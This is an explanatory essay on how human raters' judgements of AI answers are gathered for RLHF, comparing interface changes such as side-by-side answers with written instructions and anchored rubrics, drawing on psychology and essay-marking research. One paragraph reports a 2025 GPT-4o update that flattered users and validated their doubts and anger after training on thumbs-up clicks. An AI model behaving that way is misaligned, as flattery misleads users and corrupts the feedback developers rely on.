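# Designing feedback interfaces that make human raters weigh competing answers

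## How human judgements of AI answers are collected and used

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's output. Companies that build chatbots ask people which of two answers is better, or how good one answer is on a scale from 1 to 5. They then train the model towards the kind of answer people preferred, and use the same sort of judgement to check whether a new version is better than the old one. The best-known training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rose to prominence with ChatGPT. The people who make these judgements are called raters, and they include paid workers, hired specialists and ordinary users who click a button under a chatbot's reply.

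Raters' decisions depend on the layout of the task as well as on the answers. Raters may see one answer or two, and their instructions may be a long manual or a line of text above the buttons. Developers who want better judgements can therefore change what raters see and do, or what they are told, and it is not obvious which helps more. Either option costs money. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, puts a fairly small contract for such data at about half a million dollars.

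### From a click to a trained model

A developer gives a prompt, which is a question or an instruction, to a language model that can already follow requests. The model produces two or more candidate answers, and a rater reads them and clicks on the one they think is best. The software stores the click as a label that records which answer the rater preferred for that prompt.

The developer then uses many such labels to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number predicting how well raters would like the answer. The reward model then stands in for the raters, and it can score far more answers than any group of people could read. Finally, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what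 we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's training similarly, and adds that OpenAI combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result.

The reward model generalises from the raters' labels, so a habit that many raters share can affect every answer the finished model gives. Lambert lists preferences for long answers and for flattery among the biases passed on this way.

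Developers rely less on human labels than they once did. When a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or code, they often train on the result of that check. For other answers, they can replace the human rater with a language model, known as an AI judge. According to Lambert, academic studies find that preference labels from AI perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic reports in the system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

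### Ratings, comparisons and the formula that links labels to scores

An absolute rating is a score for one answer by itself, such as 4 out of 5. A comparison is a choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Most developers train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. They can also derive comparisons from ratings, by pairing a highly rated answer with a poorly rated one, or from rankings of several answers. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes the ranking interface used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs from one prompt.

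Raters score a single answer against a standard they have in mind or have read in the guidelines, but when they compare two answers, they judge each only against the other. If both answers are wrong, one is still marked as better, and the label records nothing about the error they share.

The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

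P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The formula converts the gap of 0.8 into a probability of about 0.69, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 69 times in 100. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction, and a score of 1.2 does not by itself mean that an answer is good.

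During training, the algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty on each label. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the rater's actual choice, so less expected choices receive larger penalties. In this example, the penalty is about 0.37 if the rater picks A and about 1.17 if the rater picks B. This standard form of training gives every click the same weight, whether the rater knew the subject or guessed.

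### One question on four screens

The following invented example illustrates what each layout makes possible, not what real raters would do. A user asks in which month the Earth is closest to the Sun. Answer A reads: "The Earth is closest to the Sun in early July. The shorter distance lets more solar energy reach the surface, which explains why temperatures peak in the following weeks." Answer B reads: "Early January." Answer B is correct. The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, and the distance to the Sun has little effect on them.

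Under single rating, each rater sees only one answer and doesn't know that another answer contradicts it. A rater who sees A, a full explanation in a confident tone, may well give it 5 out of 5. A rater who sees B, which is only two words long, gives it 3. If the developer later pairs the two answers by score, A becomes the preferred answer even though it is wrong. A rater who knows the fact or looks it up will mark A down even without seeing B.

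When the answers are shown side by side, even a rater who knows no astronomy can see that they contradict each other and that at least one must be wrong. That gives the rater a reason to check, but the rater may instead judge by style and choose A because it includes an explanation.

A rival-answer display requires the rater to read an argument for a competing answer before accepting or rejecting answer A. Suppose A says that Earth is closest to the Sun in July, because July is in summer, and the rival answer is January. The argument for January is that July is midwinter in Australia, so being closer to the Sun cannot be what causes summer. Such an argument helps when the rival is right, but a clever argument for a wrong rival could equally talk the rater out of a correct judgement. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposed answers before a judge, carries the same risk.

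With a confidence probe, raters report how sure they are after making their choice, without changing the answers. If two raters both pick A, one 55% sure and the other 95% sure, the probe is the only feature on any of these screens that records the difference.

### Three levers on a rater

A general instruction gives raters aims, such as being fair, being accurate, and preferring a true answer to a pleasant one. In commercial practice, it can grow into a long document. Lambert describes how the buyer and the data vendor agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and corner cases, then use the first weeks of a contract for calibration, often discarding much of the data collected in those weeks.

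A structural change alters what raters see or must do before they can submit a judgement. For example, the interface might show a second answer, or disable the submit button until the rater has opened a source.

A procedural instruction tells raters what steps to take, such as "before you choose, think of a reason why the other answer might be right". It is a borderline case because it consists of words but adds a step to the task. It asks raters to do in their heads what a rival-answer display does on the screen. However, raters can skip the step without anyone noticing, and they have to come up with the case for the rival answer themselves. That is hard if they have never thought about the question, such as why Australians celebrate Christmas in summer. If an experiment finds that such an instruction improves judgement, both sides can cite the result, because the improvement could be credited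 to the wording or to the step it adds.

Real interfaces combine different ways of making raters weigh answers. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes an interface with a structural demand: raters highlight passages they liked and disliked in two answers, then mark their reasons, then choose. The guidelines add a procedural instruction to think about both responses and the annotations before the final choice. They also ask raters to use the tie option "very, very rarely", whereas another designer would have removed the button.

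In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three interventions separately: showing people quantities that a rater normally cannot see, training them to compare in a particular way, and changing only the wording of the question. The tasks were sequences of decisions, such as a vehicle's route past coins to a goal, and the researchers measured how closely people's choices matched the preference model that the learning algorithm assumes. The display and the training both brought choices close to the assumed model. Rewording the question worked only for some preference models and settings. When trained people moved to a new kind of task, the effect of training disappeared for one of the models, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. The display result is best read as an upper limit, because it relied on knowing the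 true reward, which developers collecting preferences do not know. A closer match to an assumed model also does not make a person's judgement of a chatbot's answer more correct.

### What counts as better oversight

Oversight here means people checking what an AI system produces, and people who say that a method improves it may mean quite different things.

Agreement is how often different raters give the same label. It is easy to measure because it needs no answer key. Suppose ten raters compare the two answers about the Earth and the Sun, and nine choose July. Of the 45 possible pairs of raters, 36 gave the same label, so raw agreement is 80%. Accuracy, the share of judgements that match the known correct answer, is 10%. Researchers usually correct agreement for matches expected by chance, but this doesn't show whether raters agree because they know the answer or because they made the same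 mistake.

A single rater can also be consistent without judging the quality the developer cares about. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person will give the same labels next month and look perfectly reliable, even though the developer may have wanted to know which answer was emotionally supportive. Inconsistency is a separate problem. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

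Accuracy is the stricter test, but it needs a reference to check against. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, using the terms precision and unbiasedness, and notes that bias is difficult to estimate when human feedback is the only source of information. Experimenters therefore tend to use factual questions or puzzles with known solutions. Much preference data is different, because developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, for example when the question is which of two poems is better (Lambert, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, 2026 lecture). Applying the experimental results to such data assumes that a layout that helps raters judge facts also helps them judge poems.

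Calibration is how closely a rater's stated confidence matches how often they are right. About 80% of the judgements a rater makes at "80% sure" should prove correct. A rater who is right nine times in ten but always claims to be 60% sure is accurate but badly calibrated. Calibration matters to developers because they can use well-calibrated confidence ratings to decide which labels to check again.

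The remaining measure is the performance of the model trained on the raters' labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of answer pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and AI-written notes on what the task called for, and 3.2 points under the full protocol, which included search engines and strong AI models as aids. Better working conditions evidently produced more useful labels, but the middle condition added both instructions and new information, so its gain can't be attributed to either alone. Lambert also warns that a reward model's accuracy is "a proxy for a proxy", since what matters is the behaviour of the model it is then used to train.

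Users' approval can be a poor measure of an answer's quality, as OpenAI found in April 2025. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal for an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but it turned out to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28th, three days after completing the rollout. In an early assessment, the company said that several changes had combined to cause the problem, and that the clicks had probably made it worse because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

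### Interfaces in use, and how little anyone has tested them

The simplest interface in wide use is a single click under a reply. Chatbots also sometimes show users two answers and ask which they prefer. Arena, a public site for comparing models, does the same and lets people declare a tie. In an early tool at Anthropic, raters talked with the model, marked their preference between two replies on a graded scale, and could add notes.

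Recent research interfaces collect more detailed judgements. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first score each answer alone on points such as factual grounding, safety and format, then see the candidates side by side and make an overall choice. The ratings cover requirements that an answer must meet, and the comparison covers general quality. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared answers to coding prompts on seven dimensions, choosing A, B or a tie for each, then gave an overall preference and a confidence level of low, medium or high. Their instructions told them to ignore correctness and judge which answer better suited a described user, so factual accuracy is not a sensible standard for scoring their labels.

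Designers have little evidence for choosing among these layouts. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" and says that the effect of subtle changes is not well studied. Shi complains that alignment research treats the interface as an implementation detail. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that RLHF for language models makes a strong assumption that the interface either does not matter or has already been designed well enough. Metz and colleagues, after surveying 141 papers, recommend measuring how design variations change the feedback, which suggests that few teams do so routinely.

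*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few direct tests. Its interface uses a language model to break two long answers into separate claims and links claims on the same topic, so that raters can compare the answers point by point. In a study with 160 participants, accuracy rose by an average of 5%, and each judgement took 18 seconds longer. The gain is modest, and a developer who pays raters by the hour would have to weigh it against the extra labels they could collect in the same time.

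### Three positions

Some people favour changing the rating task. They argue that raters judge well when they can see the alternative and have to deal with it before answering, and that advice is no substitute for this. Others favour instructing raters. They argue that most bad labels come from unclear criteria and untrained people, so good guidelines, worked examples and practice will improve judgement on any interface. A third group favours judging each answer alone. They argue that comparison distorts judgement by rewarding whatever differs most visibly between two answers, and that applying a clear standard to one answer at a time measures what the developer wants to know.

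## The case for changing the task: people weigh alternatives they can see

The argument for changing the task is that some important features of an answer are hard to judge alone and easier to judge beside a second answer. People who see only one answer rarely think of a second themselves, so the interface should show them one. These are claims about human judgement in general, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on salaries, crockery and job candidates.

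### Why some features mean little on their own

A traveller abroad learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night. She knows how much money that is, but she can't tell whether it is a bargain unless she knows the local prices. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) use this example in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* to explain evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a feature is good or bad without comparing it with anything. Evaluability depends on the person as well as the feature, since a local would recognise a high price at once.

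Their account, the evaluability hypothesis, begins with options that differ in one feature. Suppose two applicants to a business school have test scores of 610 and 590, and a different person reads each application. Readers who know only that higher is better will give both applicants similar, middling ratings. If the readers also know that the average is 600, 610 looks good and 590 looks bad. If the average is 500, both look good and readers again rate them about the same. Readers who know the best and worst possible scores can place each applicant on a scale, and they separate the two more sharply when the range is narrow. (Hsee and colleagues tested this with invented scores, in a study more relevant to the case for instruction.) But a reader who has both applications can see that 610 beats 590 without knowing the average or the range.

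Judgements made separately can vary little even when the quantities differ greatly. In one survey that Hsee and colleagues cite, different groups said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

Suppose two options differ in two features, one hard to evaluate and one easy, and each option is better on one of them. People who see only one option can't judge the hard feature well, so they rely on the easy one. Seeing both options lets people compare them on each feature. This adds weight to the hard feature but little to the easy one, which was already clear. If the hard feature matters enough, the preference flips. Psychologists call this a reversal between separate evaluation, where people judge options one at a time, and joint evaluation, where they see the options together.

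In AI answers, fluency and a confident tone are plausibly easy to judge, while completeness is hard. Lectures are a close parallel. In the "Dr Fox" studies, students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers who presented little substance than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. In a 1984 review of these studies, Marsh suggested that students can judge a lecturer's expressiveness from past experience but have no similar basis for judging how much a lecture should contain. He predicted that students who compared lectures directly would be better at noticing the content. Hsee and colleagues quote this prediction without reporting a test of it.

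### How a second option reverses a preference

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one an average salary of $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. The order reversed among students who saw only one candidate, who offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced candidate and $32,700 to the one with better grades. Hsee also asked these students how good an idea they had of what each figure meant. On a scale from 1 to 4, they averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for KY programs, so they found grades easier to evaluate, as the hypothesis requires.

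The reversal was statistically clear, and the separate groups strongly favoured good grades, but the $2,000 gap in the joint group could have arisen by chance about one time in ten. In the same paper's study of second-hand music dictionaries, students who saw both books clearly valued a torn one with 20,000 entries above a pristine one with 10,000. There, the weaker evidence was for the separate groups' preference for the pristine book.

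A better test of the explanation is whether an experimenter can remove the reversal. Hsee described two CD players to 202 students. One had less distortion, and so better sound, but held 5 discs, while the other held 20. Few students knew whether a distortion of 0.01% was good or bad. Those who saw both players offered more for the better-sounding one ($228 against $204), while those who saw only one offered more for the larger one ($256 against $212). Hsee then told other groups that distortion in most players on the market ran from 0.002% to 0.012%. These students preferred the better-sounding player whether they saw both players or only one, and by similar margins.

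This is good evidence that missing context causes the reversal. It also gives some support to instructing raters instead, because one line of background information had the same effect as showing a second product. Advocates of changing the task can answer that someone had to know which line to write. Distortion has a known range that can be stated in a sentence, but it is hard to see how to write a similar sentence about the thoroughness of an explanation.

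In the first demonstration of a reversal, which Hsee and colleagues describe, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) asked people to take one side in a dispute between neighbours and consider ways of dividing some money. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people saw the two together, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Hsee and colleagues think the preference reversed because $600 is hard to judge alone, whereas anyone can see at once that a settlement is unequal.

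Neither settlement is correct, so the result shows that layout changes judgements but not that it improves them. Bazerman and others have also proposed a different explanation, that people follow what they want when judging one option and what they think they should do when comparing options. The response format changed along with the layout, since people chose between settlements in one condition and used a rating scale in the other. Both also change when an AI developer replaces 1-to-5 ratings with a choice between two answers. The programmer and CD-player studies avoid this problem because everyone in them named an amount of money.

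### When one option is plainly better

To test whether joint evaluation improves judgement, researchers need options with a known order of quality. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) used two sets of crockery. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger had the same 24 pieces, another 7 intact ones and 9 broken ones, so a buyer could throw away the broken pieces and still have seven more than in the smaller set. Students who saw only one set offered $32.69 for the smaller and $23.25 for the larger. Students who saw both offered $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger, which put the sets in the right order. Hsee found the same pattern with ice cream. People who saw only one serving offered more for seven ounces heaped above a small cup than for eight ounces in a cup too big for them, but people who saw both side by side offered more for the eight ounces.

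Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated these studies with 403 participants and a preregistered plan. The mistake in separate evaluation replicated well. The correction in joint evaluation was weaker: it replicated for the ice cream, but for the crockery the estimated effect was 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval (−0.05 to 0.23) that included zero. In *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a 2025 talk at a conference of the research-reform society SIPS, a team member suggested that the supposed mechanism may therefore be wrong.

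The replication weakens the case for comparison but doesn't refute it. People who saw both sets of crockery no longer clearly preferred the worse one, an improvement on the judgments of people who saw only one set. But the replication doesn't support assuming that people who can see two options will reliably pick the better one, even when it contains everything in the other and more.

Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option. But if people will later experience the option by itself, as most chatbot users experience an answer, they think separate evaluation may better predict satisfaction. That reservation is a starting point for the case for judging each answer alone.

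### Why raters don't supply the alternative themselves

Displaying a competing answer is necessary only if people don't routinely imagine one before judging the answer in front of them. Hsee and colleagues cite earlier experiments as evidence that people who have no alternative in view "do not automatically think of alternatives". They also describe a study by Frisch and Jones (1993), in which people recalled one decision that had turned out well and one that had turned out badly. The largest difference in how people had made those decisions was whether they had considered other courses of action first. The study relied on memory, and people may remember a decision as careless because it went wrong.

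A rater who sees only one answer still compares it with something. Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, argued in 2004 that examiners who mark work against a written description of a grade are really comparing it with other work they remember or imagine. In *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, Kimbell (2021) quotes Pollitt's concern that the imagined work is unlikely to be typical of the grade and probably differs from one examiner to the next. On this view, showing raters a second answer gives them all the same comparison, in place of private ones that nobody can inspect.

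The obvious objection is that raters could instead be given an instruction, which psychologists call "consider the opposite". Supporters of changing the task reply that anyone who proposes this concedes that the alternative matters, but lets its quality depend on the rater.

### Hiring one candidate or choosing between two

The most striking experiment in favour of this position tested whether a second option could stop people relying on a stereotype. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, *Management Science*, 2016) divided students into employees and employers. The employees did two rounds of either a maths task, adding up sets of five two-digit numbers, or a verbal task, searching for words in a grid of letters. The 554 employers then decided whose second-round score would determine their own pay, at $1 per correct answer.

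Each employer knew a candidate's gender and first-round score, and that the average score was 10. In separate evaluation, an employer saw one person and could either hire that person or take someone at random from the pool. In joint evaluation, an employer saw a man and a woman, one who had scored 10 and one who had scored 9, and could hire either or take the random draw. The researchers chose scores this close together because they expected stereotypes to matter most in close calls. First-round scores predicted second-round scores in both tasks, but gender did not in either.

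In the maths task, 65% of employers who saw only the man with a score of 9 hired him, while 44% of those who saw only the woman with a score of 10 hired her. When employers saw the two side by side, 57% chose the woman and 3% chose the man. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers picked the below-average candidate in separate evaluation, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation. Some of that drop would occur even if employers chose at random, because they had two options in separate evaluation and three in joint evaluation. But random choice would only lower the rate from a half to a third, which is still far above 8%.

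In a statistical analysis of both tasks, candidates of the gender people associate with the task were about 17 percentage points more likely to be selected in separate evaluation and about 1 point more likely in joint evaluation. One extra correct answer raised a candidate's chance of selection by about 10 points in separate evaluation, which was not statistically significant, and by 46 points in joint evaluation. The increased attention to performance is the firmer finding, because only that change remained significant when the researchers tested both in one model. In the verbal task, performance also affected selection when employers saw one candidate.

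This experiment is a problem for those who would instruct raters instead of changing the task, because employers in separate evaluation already had the relevant information. They knew the average was 10, so they could tell that a score of 9 was below average, and they stood to lose money by ignoring it. Most of those who saw the man in the maths task hired him anyway. Employers in joint evaluation largely disregarded gender, although nobody told them to. This result is in tension with the CD-player study, where a sentence of background was enough. Perhaps a rival explanation for the number, such as "men are good at maths", is harder to overcome than not knowing what the number means.

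Bohnet and colleagues offer two explanations. Seeing two candidates may shift people from intuitive to more deliberate thinking, or the second candidate may simply provide more evidence, since a woman who outscores a man gives an employer a reason to doubt the stereotype. The experiment can't distinguish the two, and the difference matters for interface design. If comparison prompts careful thought, almost any rival answer might help, but if it adds evidence, the rival has to contain something informative.

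This task also differs greatly from rating AI answers. The employers saw each candidate's performance as a number, so the better candidate was obvious once they compared them. A chatbot's answer has no such number, and most of the rater's job is working out which of two answers is more accurate.

### Marking essays by comparison

Schools provide evidence closer to that job, because an essay arrives without a quality score attached. The method goes back to the American psychologist Louis Thurstone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927, he considered people inspecting specimens of handwriting for excellence. Each specimen produces some reaction in the observer, and the observer judges one specimen better when the two reactions differ. Reactions to the same specimen vary from one occasion to the next, so people sometimes prefer the worse one, but they do so less often when the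 real gap is large. Thurstone saw that this makes it possible to work backwards, from how often one specimen wins to how far apart the two are. In its simplest form, his law is

P(A beats B) = Φ((q_A − q_B)/σ)

where q is a specimen's quality, σ is the amount of random variation in the difference between reactions, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. The Bradley-Terry model used for reward models rests on the same idea with a slightly different curve.

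Pollitt took up the method for school examinations in the 1990s because it removes one kind of bias completely. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, explain that an examiner's leniency or severity affects every absolute mark but makes no difference to which of two pieces is better. If an examiner adds the same amount s to every mark, then

(q_A + s) − (q_B + s) = q_A − q_B

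and s disappears. The cancellation works only for a bias that applies equally to both pieces. If an examiner gives extra credit for length and A is longer than B, the extra credit stays in the result. A comparison therefore protects a developer against harsh and generous raters, but not against raters who like long answers.

Supporters also argue that comparison lets experts use knowledge they can't put into words. Teachers can often recognise good work without being able to list what makes it good, and a marking scheme captures only what someone was able to write down. In a trial that Kimbell helped run, 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios, each of which took seven hours to produce. They made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs, and the resulting scale had a reported reliability of 0.95 out of 1.

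Comparison has since spread well beyond trials. The company No More Marking began with 5 schools and 256 pupils in 2016 and reports in *8 years of maintaining standards in Primary Writing in England & Wales* that it has now assessed over 2 million pieces of writing. According to Tes, a British education magazine, a study of pupils' writing found a 70% chance that a teacher and a senior moderator would give a piece the same grade under the official marking scheme, and an 88% chance with comparative judgement. Daisy Christodoulou, who co-wrote the study and works for No More Marking, credited the improvement to combining many teachers' judgements. Averaging several teachers' absolute marks would also cancel some of their errors, so the side-by-side layout can't account for all 18 points.

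The main objection is that adaptive pairing inflates those reliability figures. In the portfolio trial, software matched pieces whose estimated scores were close, because close matches give more information. If A has a probability p of beating B, the information in one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and only 0.09 when A wins nine times in ten. But the early estimates depend partly on luck. An essay that wins a few comparisons by chance moves up the scale, and the software then stops pairing it with the weaker essays that might have shown the wins to be a fluke. As a result, the scores spread out more than the real differences justify, which raises the usual reliability figure, which *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* explains as the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences.

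Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an examinations body, demonstrated the problem in simulations in 2015. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then confirmed it with real English essays. Adaptive pairing gave a reported reliability of 0.97. When judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, it was 0.82, and a separate study without adaptive pairing gave 0.70. The scale from that last study still matched the principal examiner's marks slightly better than the adaptive scale did. Kimbell recounts another case, in which two teams of judges ranked the same essays. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64.

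The developers accepted the criticism and changed the software. Their simulations showed that the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds of judging and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended pairing pieces that differ more in quality, so that the better one should win at odds of at least about 4.5 to 1, and running at least 12 to 15 rounds before trusting the figure. Kimbell reports that Bramley agreed this would remove the inflation but still asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since random pairing avoids the problem and only takes longer. Some in the industry had already reached that view. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

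The objection therefore concerns how software selects pairs. Comparison itself still works, though its reliability figures are more modest. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 sets of comparison data in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They consider the standard reliability figure a usable guide to whether different judges would agree, provided researchers require 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

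Two things limit what AI developers can learn from this. First, reliability measures agreement between judges, and essays have no answer key, so a reliable scale can still reward the wrong qualities. Second, an essay's place on the scale depends on ten or more comparisons, often by different teachers, whereas an AI answer may be compared with only one other answer, by one rater. Essay assessment is now also borrowing from AI. In *Innovative Assessment for Schools*, No More Marking recommends that AI judges make 90% of the comparisons and humans 10%, so that each piece of writing gets 18 AI judgements and 2 human ones.

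### What a rival answer exposes

In the earlier question about when the Earth is closest to the Sun, answer A says early July and gives a fluent explanation, while answer B says only "Early January". A rater who knows no astronomy will find the month hard to judge and the fluency of the explanation easy. The evaluability hypothesis predicts that seeing a second answer will help in this situation.

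However, Hsee and colleagues assume in their analysis that people know which direction is better (more experience, less distortion, more intact plates). A rater who sees "July" next to "January" doesn't have that knowledge, so the contradiction helps only if it prompts the rater to check. Otherwise, the rater still decides based on the feature that is easy to judge.

Omissions fit the theory better. Suppose a third answer, C, reads: "Early January. The Earth is then about 3% closer to the Sun than in July, but the seasons come from the tilt of its axis." B looks complete until the rater sees it next to C, and the rater doesn't need to know any astronomy to notice what B leaves out. Comparison also exposes padding, because a two-word reply shows how much of a longer one the user never asked for. It exposes unwarranted certainty too, if one answer states as fact what the other describes as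 disputed.

Comparing two answers doesn't reveal mistakes they share. If both say Earth is closest to the Sun in July, the rater sees them agree and may become more confident in the error than if they had seen only one answer. If both give the right month but add that distance causes the seasons, the rater will compare their wording and miss the false explanation. The same happens when the user's question contains a mistake, such as "Why does being closer to the Sun make July so hot?", and both answers accept it. Shared errors are likely to be common, since the candidate answers often come from the same model. A designer can reduce the risk by taking the second answer from a different model, or by asking for one that disagrees with the first. Otherwise the rater has to catch the mistake with outside knowledge or a source, just as they would with a single answer.

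## The case for better instructions, rubrics and training

A specialist can write down what a correct answer should say before the raters start. Suppose the specialist notes that a correct answer says Earth is closest to the Sun in early January and does not attribute the seasons to that distance. A rater who knows no astronomy can then reject an answer that says July, even if the competing answer says July too. A written standard also stays the same from one task to the next, whereas in a comparison a mediocre answer can look good beside a weak one.

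People who favour instruction think raters disagree mainly because nobody has given them a common standard.

### Raters who want different things

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of AI answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second, format in 20% and 32%, and a prompt open to two readings in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%.

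In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two raters may both read carefully and still disagree about which answer is better because they lack a shared rule about length, which a line in the guidelines could give them.

Zhang and colleagues instead regard most of these disagreements as differences of taste, which a reward model should represent rather than average away. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as disagreement caused by unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience and is worth recording. Advocates of instruction can accept this distinction and still argue that a company with one default assistant has to pick a length for the necklace answer.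 OpenAI's InstructGPT team was open about making such choices. In a passage that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes, the team wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". On that view, raters extend the designers' judgement, and a rater who departs from it has made a mistake.

The best evidence that a written standard can replace raters' personal ones comes from content moderation. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful. Another used a short definition to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and the third made the same judgement using detailed guidelines. On a scale where 0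 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.20 for personal feelings, 0.15 with the short definition and 0.78 with the detailed guidelines.

The short definition didn't improve agreement, which suggests that general instructions such as "be fair and accurate" may not help much either. The large gain in agreement came from guidelines that spelled out how to decide, but the experiment didn't test whether those guidelines classified hate speech correctly. Whether something is hate speech is also a narrower question than which of two answers is better.

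### Giving a single answer a scale

Advocates of instruction say that people who judge a single option have no scale to judge it by, and that a sentence can give them one, as it did for the CD players.

Hsee and colleagues tested this with 294 students, who imagined working in a university admissions office. Each student read about one applicant, Jane, who had taken an entrance exam in her own country. They all learned that the exam was a good measure of potential and that higher scores were better. Jane's score was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400, depending on the version. Some students knew nothing else about the exam, some knew that the average was 1,250, and some knew that the worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400. They rated Jane's potential from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good), and nobody saw a second applicant. The average ratings were:

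| What students knew about the exam | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without information about the exam, students rated the best score only 0.71 points higher than the worst, and no two scores received significantly different ratings. Students who knew the average separated low scores from high ones, but didn't distinguish 1,100 from 1,200, or 1,300 from 1,400. Students who knew both ends of the range distinguished all four scores, and rated the best 5.26 points higher than the worst.

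A rater who scores answers from 1 to 5 with no description of the levels is in much the same position as the students in the first row. Guidelines that describe only an acceptable answer resemble the average, so they should help raters tell good from bad, but not good from excellent. A developer who wants the finer distinctions of the last row needs to describe the ends of the scale too.

This is the reasoning behind rubrics with anchored levels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, used a seven-point scale and described three of its points for each quality. For coverage, a summary scored 1 if it contained nothing relevant to the post, 4 if it lacked at least one important piece of information, and 7 if it covered everything important. For accuracy, a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score at most 5. Raters also saw summaries that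 the researchers had scored, with explanations. These partly address Pollitt's worry that each examiner compares work with something different from memory, because they give all raters the same examples to remember.

The analogy with Jane's exam is imperfect because students were given her score and only had to judge how good it was, while someone rating a summary must first decide which information is important. The anchors don't settle that. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1991 finding by Beattie and Baron that information about a range changed how people judged unfamiliar things but not familiar ones, so anchors should help new raters more than experienced ones.

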